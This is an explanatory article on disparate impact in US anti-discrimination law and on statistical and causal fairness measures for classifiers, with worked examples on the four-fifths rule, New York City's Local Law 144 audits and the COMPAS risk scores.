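# Measures of disparate impact in classification and their relation to causal definitions

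## What is disparate impact, and how does it apply to a classifier?

A rule has a disparate impact when it applies to everyone but falls more heavily on one group than on another. The term comes from United States civil rights law, which distinguishes it from disparate treatment, meaning treating a person worse because of a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on the basis of which the law forbids unjustified disadvantage. Fourteen State Attorneys General, in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, give a policy that women cannot be police officers as an example of intentional discrimination. A minimum height for police officers would raise a question of disparate impact, since it applies to both sexes but excludes more women than men. Disparate impact is not unlawful in itself, and a police force would have a defence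 if it could show that the work requires tall officers.

Employers, lenders and courts now make many decisions using classifiers, programs that sort people into categories based on recorded facts about them. A classifier usually applies one formula to everybody, so critics more often accuse its users of disparate impact than of disparate treatment. Researchers have proposed many measures of that impact. Some, such as the share of each group that the classifier selects, use only the records. Others are causal and depend on what would have happened under another condition, for instance if the employer had dropped a requirement. The two kinds of measure can produce different results for the same classifier.

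### Griggs and the three-step test

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had confined Black employees at its power plant in North Carolina to the Labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. In 1955 the company began to require a high-school diploma for entry to the other departments. It added two aptitude tests on 2 July 1965, the day that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, took effect. The requirements did not mention race, but in the 1960 census 34% of white men in North Carolina had a diploma, against 18% of Black men. In a separate case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the same two. These figures describe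 a state's population and another employer's candidates, so they approximate pass rates at the plant only if its workers resembled those groups.

The lower courts found that the company had adopted its requirements without intending to discriminate. The Supreme Court accepted that finding but still ruled against the company. Chief Justice Burger wrote for a unanimous Court that Title VII forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation" unless the employer can show that they relate to job performance. Duke Power could not show this. It had never studied whether the diploma or the tests predicted good work, and employees who met neither requirement were performing satisfactorily in the departments concerned. But Burger added that Congress had not guaranteed anyone a job regardless of qualifications, and that it had forbidden preference for any group, minority or majority.

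Congress wrote disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A case that reaches judgment now has three steps, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel set out in its opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

1. **The statistical showing.** The plaintiff must demonstrate that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The evidence is usually a comparison of selection rates, a group's selection rate being the share of its members who receive the favourable decision. Federal agencies have long taken a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign.
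2. **Business necessity.** The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. **A less discriminatory alternative.** If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt another practice that would reduce the disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel adds that the alternative must be equally effective, a phrase that it takes from earlier Supreme Court decisions.

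The burden of proof at the second step has shifted twice. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court held that an employer need only produce some evidence of a business justification, and that the plaintiff had to persuade the court that the justification failed. Congress moved the burden back to the employer in 1991. The change matters most when the evidence is poor. If nobody can establish whether a test predicts good work, the employer now loses, whereas the plaintiff would have lost under *Wards Cove*.

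The Court has since found the same kind of liability in the federal statutes on age discrimination and, in 2015, on housing. European Union and United Kingdom law has a related idea called indirect discrimination. There, too, a claimant shows that a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, and the defendant may justify the rule by showing that it is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim.

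### The position in the United States in late 2026

The federal executive has turned against the doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which commits the government to eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible, on the ground that employers who fear it will balance their results by race, which is itself disparate treatment. The usual example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that New Haven had violated the ban on disparate treatment by discarding a promotion exam on which white firefighters had outscored others. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other agencies adopted in 1978, are unconstitutional. In its view, the law reaches only practices that suggest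 a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and courts should presume that aptitude tests are job-related. This is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, in which Duke Power lost over its aptitude tests although the courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office replies that the company's history of segregation, and the date it introduced the tests, created a serious risk that the discrimination was intentional. In August the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer-protection agency, voted 2–0 to stop pursuing disparate-impact claims. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, noted that other federal agencies had already taken that position.

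The text of Title VII has not changed. Christopher Patrick, an employment lawyer, told SHRM, an association for human-resources staff, that the June opinion altered neither the statute nor the regulations and that private plaintiffs could still sue. The 14 State Attorneys General said in September that neither the President nor a federal agency can rewrite an act of Congress, and that state laws remain in force. Federal agencies are, however, moving to drop the Uniform Guidelines. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed them from its own hiring rules. In October the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to rescind "decades-old" hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are almost certainly the Uniform Guidelines, since the National Law Review had listed their rescission among the EEOC's planned actions. On 29 October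 the EEOC also revoked its separate guidance on arrest and conviction records, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*.

### Classifiers and the confusion matrix

A binary classifier is a rule that puts each person into one of two classes. Most classifiers compute a score *s*(*X*) from a person's recorded features *X*, such as years of experience or answers to a questionnaire, and compare the score with a cutoff *t*. The prediction *Ŷ* is 1 if *s*(*X*) ≥ *t*, and 0 otherwise. *Y* is the true outcome that *Ŷ* predicts, and *A* is the protected attribute.

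Suppose an employer uses a program to predict whether each applicant would perform well in a job (*Y* = 1), and hires everyone for whom the prediction *Ŷ* is 1. Here a prediction of 1 leads to the favourable decision, which is being hired. In other settings a prediction of 0 leads to the favourable decision, as when a judge releases a defendant whose predicted risk of rearrest is low. A "positive" prediction means only that *Ŷ* = 1, so it may be bad for the person who receives it.

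An employer with such a program is in much the same position as Duke Power. Leaving *A* out of *X* removes the plainest form of disparate treatment, but it may not reduce the impact, because other features can be closely associated with group membership, as a diploma was in North Carolina. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff might challenge the whole program, one of its inputs or the cutoff. The employer would respond with evidence that the score predicts good work. The plaintiff might then propose different inputs or a lower cutoff as the less discriminatory alternative.

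Comparing each prediction with the truth gives four possible cases, and a table that counts them is a confusion matrix. Here are invented counts for two groups of 100 applicants each:

| Case | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True positive: hired, performs well | 40 | 24 |
| False positive: hired, performs poorly | 10 | 14 |
| False negative: rejected, would have performed well | 10 | 6 |
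| True negative: rejected, would have performed poorly | 40 | 56 |

The base rate, P(*Y* = 1 | *A* = *a*), is the share of a group that truly has the outcome. The true positives and false negatives together make up 50 of the 100 people in group 1 and 30 of the 100 in group 2, so the base rates are 50% and 30%. The employer hires 50 people from group 1 and 38 from group 2.

A difference in base rates does not prove a difference in ability, because base rates depend on who applied, what schooling and experience the applicants had been able to get, and how the employer measures performance. If supervisors underrate good work by members of group 2, that group's recorded base rate will fall even though the work is the same.

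### Potential outcomes and causal graphs

No employer could fill in that whole table, because the last two rows concern people the employer turned away, and nobody saw how they would have performed. Statisticians call their performance if hired a potential outcome, which is what would happen to a person under a stated condition, whether or not that condition occurred.

The same idea applies to the hiring decision. Suppose an employer requires a diploma. For each applicant, let *D*(1) be the decision with the requirement and *D*(0) the decision without it, where 1 means hired and 0 means rejected. The effect of the requirement on that applicant is *D*(1) − *D*(0). An applicant with *D*(1) = 0 and *D*(0) = 1 lost the job because of the requirement. Nobody can observe both values for one person, since each applicant is judged either with the requirement or without it. Researchers therefore estimate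 average effects over groups. They can do this directly if, for example, a company imposes the requirement at randomly chosen branches.

Suppose that with the requirement the employer hires 40% of group 1 and 20% of group 2. The gap is 20 percentage points, and anyone with the hiring records can compute it. How much of it is due to the requirement depends on what the employer would have done without it:

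| | Group 1 hired | Group 2 hired | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the requirement (observed) | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Without it, first possibility | 45% | 35% | 10 points |
| Without it, second possibility | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

On the first possibility the requirement accounts for 10 of the 20 points. On the second it costs both groups jobs in equal measure and adds nothing to the gap. The hiring records are identical in the two cases. In symbols, the statistical measure is

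P(*D* = 1 | *A* = 1) − P(*D* = 1 | *A* = 2),

and the contribution of the requirement is that quantity minus

P(*D*(0) = 1 | *A* = 1) − P(*D*(0) = 1 | *A* = 2).

The first expression describes the data, while the second describes an alternative to what happened. To estimate the second, an analyst needs an experiment or assumptions about how the employer chooses. Most disputes about measures of disparate impact concern this difference. The alternative can be a different hiring practice, but some causal definitions instead suppose a change in the person's group, and others a change in the decision the person received.

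Analysts often state their assumptions in a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. Religion makes a convenient example of a protected attribute, because it is easy to see what might influence it:

```
            Home region
            /         \
           v           v
     Religion -------> Hired?
           \           ^
            v         /
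             Diploma
```

Home region is a common cause of religion and hiring. Where people grow up influences which religion they have and also whether they get the job, perhaps because the employer prefers applicants who live nearby. If one faith is concentrated in a distant region, its members will be hired less often even if the employer ignores religion and every applicant has a diploma. The diploma is an intermediate variable. Religion influences whether an applicant has one, for example because one faith's schools have fewer places in the upper years, and the diploma influences the hiring decision. The arrow straight from religion to hiring stands for any influence that does not pass through the diploma, such as an interviewer's prejudice.

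The distinction affects which comparison an analyst should make. To find the whole effect of religion on hiring, an analyst would compare applicants of different faiths from the same region, which removes the contribution of region as a common cause. Comparing only applicants who also have the same diploma status would remove part of the effect itself, because in this example religion affects hiring partly through diplomas.

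An analyst cannot tell from the records whether a variable such as home region is an intermediate variable. Suppose the top left arrow is reversed, so that religion influences home region because families move to live near others of their faith. The new graph fits exactly the same sets of records as the old one, but region is now an intermediate variable, and a gap that the analyst had attributed to geography becomes part of the effect of religion.

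## How are selection rates compared, and why do the measures disagree?

A plaintiff in a disparate-impact case usually starts from two selection rates. Write *p*₁ for the rate of the advantaged group and *p*₂ for the rate of the disadvantaged group. In the confusion matrix above, *p*₁ = 0.50 and *p*₂ = 0.38. There are four common ways to compare them:

| Measure | Formula | Value here | Value if the rates are equal |
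| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection-rate ratio | *p*₂ / *p*₁ | 0.76 | 1 |
| Parity gap | *p*₁ − *p*₂ | 12 points | 0 |
| Ratio of rejection rates | (1 − *p*₂) / (1 − *p*₁) | 1.24 | 1 |
| Odds ratio | *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) / *p*₂(1 − *p*₁) | 1.63 | 1 |

Lawyers also call the selection-rate ratio the impact ratio or the adverse impact ratio. Statistical parity, or demographic parity, holds when the parity gap is zero. A group's odds are its selection rate divided by its rejection rate, here 50 to 50 for group 1 and 38 to 62 for group 2. The odds ratio gives the same disparity whether an analyst counts rejections or hires.

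The four measures always agree on which group does worse. They can disagree on how much worse, and so on which of two practices has the larger impact, or whether a new practice is an improvement on the old one. None of them depends on the number of applicants, so none shows whether a difference could easily be due to chance. For that, courts use significance tests. The simplest is the *z*-test, which divides the parity gap by the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce:

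*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants in the groups, and *p̄* is the selection rate of all applicants together. If selection were unrelated to group, *z* would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. In the hiring example *z* is 1.7, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The chi-squared test is equivalent when there are two groups, since its statistic is *z*². Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, takes the number of hires as given and calculates how likely each division of them between the groups would be if the employer had picked at random. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the Supreme Court suggested that chance is a doubtful explanation for a difference of more than two or three standard deviations, and courts have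 often used that threshold in employment cases.

### The four-fifths rule

The selection-rate ratio is prominent because of the rule that a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, traced the rule to guidance that California issued in 1972. They could find no official reason for the number, only a recollection from a meeting of its drafters. By that account, some drafters wanted a threshold of 70%, others wanted 90%, and they compromised on 80%. The drafters would have preferred to begin with a significance test, but they thought it impractical for the state's enforcement staff. They chose a ratio that anyone could compute and reserved significance tests for practices that failed it.

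A federal office that oversaw government contractors used the same threshold in a 1974 memo, and the agencies behind the Uniform Guidelines adopted it in 1978. They wrote that they would "generally" regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The agencies needed a way to choose cases. Watkins and Chen report that the EEOC alone faced up to 80,000 investigations a year at the time.

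The agencies also listed exceptions. A smaller difference could count as adverse impact if it was both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not count if the numbers were small. But employers had a strong reason to treat 0.8 as a cutoff. They did not have to validate a test that had no adverse impact, and validation was expensive because it required a formal study showing that the test predicted job performance.

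Courts have never adopted the four-fifths rule as the definition of disparate impact. According to a footnote in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the rule "has not provided more than a rule of thumb for the courts", and federal appeals courts have taken the same view. In *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim cite cases in which plaintiffs failed with ratios below 0.8 because the samples were small, and others in which employers with ratios above 0.8 still had to defend their practices.

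*Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) concerned the Boston police department's use of hair tests for drugs. About 1.3% of Black officers and cadets tested positive for cocaine, against about 0.3% of white ones. The pass rates were about 98.7% and 99.7%, a ratio of 0.99, but Black officers failed at more than four times the rate of white officers. The appeals court held that the plaintiffs had made their statistical showing.

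The EEOC's planned rescission of its part of the guidelines would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines.

### Sample size

Raghavan and Kim illustrate the rule's main statistical defect with two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10. The table adds a firm with 1,000 of each, and a fourth with higher selection rates and 10,000 of each:

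| Applicants per group | Hired, group 1 | Hired, group 2 | Selection-rate ratio | *z* | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 30 | 20 | 0.67 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 0.67 | 5.2 | below 0.000001 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 0.90 | 7.1 | below 0.000001 |

The first three firms fail the four-fifths rule by the same margin, but only the third has strong evidence against it. At the smallest firm the rule is meaningless. Five hires cannot divide more evenly between two groups than three and two, so every possible outcome fails. If that firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, as Raghavan and Kim point out, the adverse impact would have been against men. (The *z*-test is itself unreliable with numbers this small. Fisher's exact test gives a probability of 1, because no division of the hires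 could have been closer to equal.)

The fourth firm passes the rule easily, but chance is not a credible explanation for its 5-point gap. Whether the gap is large enough to matter is a separate question. With rates of 50% and 45%, the difference becomes significant at the 5% level once each group has about 770 applicants. A large employer can therefore fail a significance test over a difference that would not be significant at a small employer. With enough data, almost any real selection process will fail, because few processes treat two groups exactly alike. A non-significant result from a small employer does little to clear it. Raghavan and Kim report that courts use no fixed formula and consider both the size of the difference and its significance. That seems right, because neither can replace the other. A significant result rules out chance as a plausible explanation but does not identify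 which other explanation is true.

### Selectivity and the cutoff

Measures of size also disagree among themselves, and more data will not settle those disagreements. Raghavan and Kim compare a very selective employer, which hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, with one that hires 90% and 73%:

| | Selective employer | Unselective employer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.75 | 0.81 |
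| Parity gap | 0.5 points | 17 points |
| Ratio of rejection rates | 1.01 | 2.7 |
| Odds ratio | 1.3 | 3.3 |

Only the selective employer fails the four-fifths rule. But if each employer had 1,000 Black applicants, equal selection rates would have given jobs to 5 more of them at the selective employer and 170 more at the unselective one. The unselective employer's difference is also easier to detect with a significance test. It would be significant at the 5% level with a little over 40 applicants in each group, while the selective employer's would require about 5,300. Raghavan and Kim decline to say which employer's practice is worse without knowing more about the job, but they doubt that it is the selective employer's, which affects far fewer people.

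These are two different employers. The same thing happens when a single employer moves the cutoff of a single test. Suppose that scores in each group follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with the same spread, and that the average in group 2 is half a standard deviation lower. The distributions never change. Only the cutoff does:

| Group 1 passing | Group 2 passing | Selection-rate ratio | Parity gap | Ratio of rejection rates | Odds ratio |
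| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 87% | 0.92 | 8 points | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 63% | 0.79 | 17 points | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 31% | 0.62 | 19 points | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 4% | 0.37 | 6 points | 1.07 | 2.9 |

The employer becomes more selective with each row of the table. The disparity appears to get much worse when measured by the selection-rate ratio, which falls from 0.92 to 0.37, but appears to be disappearing when measured by the ratio of rejection rates, which falls from 2.5 to almost 1. The parity gap grows and then shrinks. The odds ratio changes least, but it is not constant.

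The ratio of pass rates and the ratio of failure rates can disagree because each is sensitive when the event it counts is rare. When nearly everyone passes, failures are rare and come disproportionately from the lower-scoring group, so the failure rates differ by a large factor while the pass rates are both close to 100%. When hardly anyone passes, the few passes come disproportionately from the higher-scoring group, so the pass rates differ by a large factor instead. A plaintiff challenging a test that most people pass will therefore prefer to compare failure rates, as in the Boston case, and the employer will prefer to compare pass rates.

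So the employer in the table could comply with the four-fifths rule without improving its test, by lowering the cutoff until about 81% of group 1 passed. The additional people who pass may benefit. But if the employer then ranks everyone who passed by the same score and interviews from the top, most of the disadvantage will return at the next stage, outside the scope of an audit of the first stage. Many employers never apply a cutoff. Some work down a ranked list until a candidate accepts, and others give a recruiter the score as one consideration among several, so an analyst who imposes a cutoff to compute a selection rate is measuring a decision that nobody made. Raghavan and Kim conclude that comparing selection rates is useful for diagnosing a disparity after the fact, if it isn't done mechanically, but they object more strongly to using selection rates as a target when building a classifier.

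### From rule of thumb to metric

Computer scientists took up the rule in the 2010s. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, defined a data set as having disparate impact if

P(*C* = YES | *X* = 0) / P(*C* = YES | *X* = 1) ≤ 0.8,

where *C* is the decision, *X* = 1 is the majority group and *X* = 0 is the minority. This is the selection-rate ratio with a threshold attached. They acknowledged that the Supreme Court had resisted any rigid formula, that business necessity can excuse a disparate impact, and, in a footnote, that their definition takes no account of statistical significance.

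Watkins and Chen object that a formula of this kind should not be called "disparate impact", and they show how it departs from the federal text. The agencies said that a low ratio would generally be evidence of adverse impact, but the metric defines a low ratio as disparate impact, which leaves out the exceptions and the defence of business necessity. The agencies were writing about employment and about race, sex and ethnic group, whereas the metric covers any favourable decision and any attribute with two values. The agencies also compared each group with the one that had the highest rate, while Feldman and colleagues compare the minority with the majority.

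Dividing the minority's selection rate by the majority's, rather than dividing each group's rate by the highest, can reverse the result. Suppose an employer hires 40% of the majority and 60% of a minority. The metric is 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, well above the 0.8 threshold. Under the federal guidelines, the majority's ratio is 0.40/0.60 = 0.67, which would count as evidence of adverse impact against the majority. Watkins and Chen propose correcting the metric by dividing every group's rate by the highest group's rate and reporting the lowest result. With two groups, the 0.8 threshold then requires the original ratio to lie between 0.8 and 1.25.

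The correction does not resolve their main complaint, because no formula can turn a reason for further inquiry into a final judgment. Feldman and colleagues stated most of the necessary caveats, but these got lost as the metric spread. Watkins and Chen examined seven software packages for measuring fairness and found that six suggested a threshold of 80%. The documentation of one, Audit-AI, described it as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Another, Aequitas, applied the range from 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures, including false positive rates, without support from the federal guidelines. Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold, but Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who wanted one and took 80% from a rival package.

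*AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination by AI agents, still equates the adverse-impact doctrine with the 80% comparison. It correctly divides by the highest group selection rate rather than the majority group's rate, and its documentation describes it as a screen to run before deployment, not a compliance audit.

### Predicting the group from the data

Feldman and colleagues also connected the ratio to a problem that machine learning is good at, predicting a person's group from the rest of the record. They proved that if nobody can make that prediction much better than chance, no classifier that uses the same record can select the groups at very different rates.

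The balanced error rate of guesses about group membership is the average of the share of group 1 that the guesser puts in group 2 and the share of group 2 that the guesser puts in group 1. Tossing a coin gives 1/2, and perfect guessing gives 0. Because each group has equal weight, always naming the larger group does no better than tossing a coin.

The proof treats the selection decision as a guess. Guess "group 1" for everyone the classifier selects and "group 2" for everyone it rejects. This is wrong for the members of group 1 whom it rejects, a share of 1 − *p*₁, and for the members of group 2 whom it selects, a share of *p*₂. The balanced error rate is therefore

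(1 − *p*₁ + *p*₂) / 2 = (1 − parity gap) / 2.

Now suppose that the selection-rate ratio is 0.8 or less, so that *p*₁ is at least 1.25 times *p*₂. Writing β for *p*₂, the parity gap is at least β/4, and the balanced error rate is at most

1/2 − β/8.

If β = 0.4, the classifier selects 40% of group 2, and the threshold is 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. When the ratio is exactly 0.8, the classifier selects 50% of group 1, so the guesser is wrong about 50% of group 1 and 40% of group 2, which averages to the same 45%. So if the best possible guesser has a balanced error rate above 0.45, no classifier that uses these data and selects 40% of group 2 can have a ratio of 0.8 or less.

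An auditor can use this to clear a data set without seeing the employer's program. The auditor trains the best guesser available and compares its error with the threshold. Feldman and colleagues tried the method on versions of three data sets, including the exam results of 118 firefighters from *Ricci v. DeStefano*. No data set that the method cleared showed a disparate impact with any of the three types of classifier they used.

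The converse also holds. If a guesser's error is at or below the threshold, a classifier that selects everyone the guesser puts in group 1 fails the rule (β is then the share of group 2 that this new classifier selects). This shows only that a disparate impact is possible with these data, and the employer may be using them in a way that produces none.

The method requires the best possible guesser to clear a data set, because a mediocre one may clear data that a better one would not. It is also of little use for auditing selective employers. If an employer selects 2% of group 2 and 2.5% of group 1, the ratio is 0.8 but the threshold is 0.4975, which an auditor could hardly distinguish from a coin toss. The measures again conflict because the accuracy of the guesses depends on the parity gap while the four-fifths rule depends on the ratio, and at low selection rates a bad ratio can occur with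 a tiny gap. Feldman and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by interviewing many members of the disadvantaged group whom it did not intend to hire, which would lower β.

### The applicant pool

All these measures take the denominator of each selection rate as given. Suppose an employer hires everyone who passes a test. In group 1, 40 of 100 applicants pass, and in group 2, 18 of 50 do. The rates are 40% and 36%, and the ratio is 0.90. The employer then advertises more widely among group 2 and attracts another 50 applicants, of whom 8 pass. Group 2's rate drops to 26% and the ratio to 0.65, even though the employer now hires 26 of its members instead of 18. Conversely, an employer with a reputation for hostility toward group 2 could have a high ratio because only the group's strongest members apply. The agencies that wrote the 1978 guidelines noted that special recruitment or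 discouragement of applicants could distort the comparison.

When figures on applicants are missing or misleading, a plaintiff may compare the people hired with a wider population. Watkins and Chen give the example of a fire department that recruits from all of New York City to serve Brooklyn. One could compare the proportion of women among Brooklyn's firefighters with the proportion in the borough or in the whole city. Courts have rejected some claims because the plaintiff chose too broad a population, but they have also accepted figures for the general population, much as the Supreme Court did in *Griggs* with diploma rates for all of North Carolina. Confining the pool to qualified people is one way to adjust for qualifications, which raises its own difficulties. Users of the computer scientists' metric tend not to notice that they are choosing a pool, because the pool is whoever appears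 in the data set.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires the selection-rate ratio for some hiring software. Under Local Law 144, employers may use an automated employment decision tool (software that substantially assists in choosing candidates for hiring or promotion) only if it has had a bias audit within the past year and they have published a summary of the audit. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law under a rule that took effect on 5 July 2023, according to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

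If the tool selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The city calls the result the impact ratio. If the tool produces a score, the auditor instead uses the "scoring rate", which DCWP's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* defines as the share of a group scoring above the median of the whole sample. When DCWP proposed the rule in 2022, it described the comparison of selection rates as consistent with the federal guidelines. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

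Because the audit uses the median score as its cutoff, its impact ratio can differ from the ratio at the cutoff an employer actually uses. With the two score distributions from the earlier table and groups of equal size, about 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 score above the overall median, so the audit gives an impact ratio of 0.67 for every employer with such applicants. The actual ratio is 0.37 for an employer whose cutoff passes 10% of group 1, and 0.92 for one whose cutoff passes 95% of group 1.

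For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By early November 2024 they had 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. They could not tell how many of the other companies were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software. The law requires a new audit every year for any tool still in use, but they could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

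In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. The 53% figure is hard to interpret because an audit that reports more ratios is more likely to include a low one, and ratios for the smallest groups are the least stable. The law allows auditors to leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, so Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants often had no ratio.

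Under the city's definition, the highest rate is the denominator, so no impact ratio should exceed 1. But 54% of the published audits contained one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could be the comparison. Audits may also pool data from several employers, which makes it hard to learn anything about a particular one. In 16% of the reports, the auditors used test data instead of real applicants' records, and some of that data was scores from a random-number generator.

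Missing data was the biggest problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several these applicants outnumbered those who had. To test the effect, Gerchick and colleagues calculated what the impact ratios would be if all the unidentified applicants belonged to one group. Suppose a tool selects 40 of a group's 100 known members, another 50 applicants are unidentified, and the highest group's selection rate is 50%. The published impact ratio is 0.80. If all 50 belong to the group and the tool rejected them, the group's rate is 40/150, or 27%, and its ratio is 0.53. If the tool selected them all, the rate is 90/150, or 60%, and the ratio is 1.2. Under the worst assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this assumption is extreme, since the unidentified applicants cannot all belong to every group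 at once. When they instead divided the unidentified applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement of the law and found it "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's client note *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticised how the department handled complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The department has since gained more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. In November another law firm, WilmerHale, told clients in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general, which may or may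 not extend to Local Law 144.

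## What do differences in error rates show?

Selection rates don't measure how people turn out. An employer that hires 50% of one group and 38% of another might be rejecting good workers from the second group, or it might be hiring every good worker in both. Error rates distinguish these cases because they compare people who had the same outcome. Error rates became prominent in 2016, in a dispute over a program that scores criminal defendants.

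### The COMPAS scores

COMPAS, a product of the company Northpointe, scores a defendant's risk of committing another offence from 1 to 10. It labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, journalists obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and matched them to court and jail records. They counted defendants as recidivists if the police arrested them for a new offence within two years. Following Northpointe's own guide, which said that medium and high scores attract more interest from supervising agencies, they combined those two labels as "higher risk":

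| Case | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True positive: higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive: higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| False negative: low risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| True negative: low risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

All the usual measures follow from these eight counts:

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
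| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate (rearrested, among all) | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled low risk, among all | 41% | 65% |
| False positive rate (higher risk, among those not rearrested) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (low risk, among those rearrested) | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| Rearrested, among those labelled low risk | 35% | 29% |

The favourable result is a low-risk label. The selection-rate ratio is 0.41/0.65, or 0.63, so COMPAS would fail the four-fifths rule if that rule applied to it. But ProPublica focused on the error rates. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher-risk. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been labelled low-risk. When ProPublica counted only high scores as risky,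 the false positive rate for Black defendants was about three times that for white defendants.

Northpointe replied that these were the wrong rates to compare. A judge who sees a higher-risk label wants to know how often people with that label reoffend, and the rates were about the same for Black (63%) and white (59%) defendants. This argument is weaker for the low-risk label, where 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants were rearrested, a difference too large to attribute to chance (*z* = 3.7).

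According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the journalists' counts are wrong because they include some recidivists whose scores were too recent for a full two years of follow-up but leave out comparable people who had not reoffended. This raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, since each is calculated only among people with the same outcome, but it changes the figures that Northpointe relied on. If the overall error rates stay the same, correcting the rearrest rate lowers the share of higher-risk defendants who were rearrested from 61% to about 52%.

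### Equalized odds, equal opportunity and predictive parity

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, turned the comparison of error rates into a general criterion. A classifier satisfies equalized odds if its false positive rate and its false negative rate are each the same in every group:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = 1) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = 2), for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1.

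Equalized odds requires the prediction to be statistically independent of group among people with the same true outcome. Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that applies only to people whose outcome merits the favourable decision. In lending, it requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, but it places no condition on people who would default. For COMPAS, it applies to defendants who would not be rearrested, so it requires equal false positive rates.

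Predictive parity reverses the order of conditioning. It starts from the prediction and asks about the outcome:

P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = *ŷ*, *A* = 1) = P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = *ŷ*, *A* = 2), for *ŷ* = 0 and *ŷ* = 1.

When *ŷ* = 1, this probability is called the positive predictive value. Many authors, including Northpointe's critics, use "predictive parity" to mean only that this value is equal across groups, with no requirement for *ŷ* = 0. COMPAS fails equalized odds and equal opportunity by a wide margin but comes fairly close to predictive parity.

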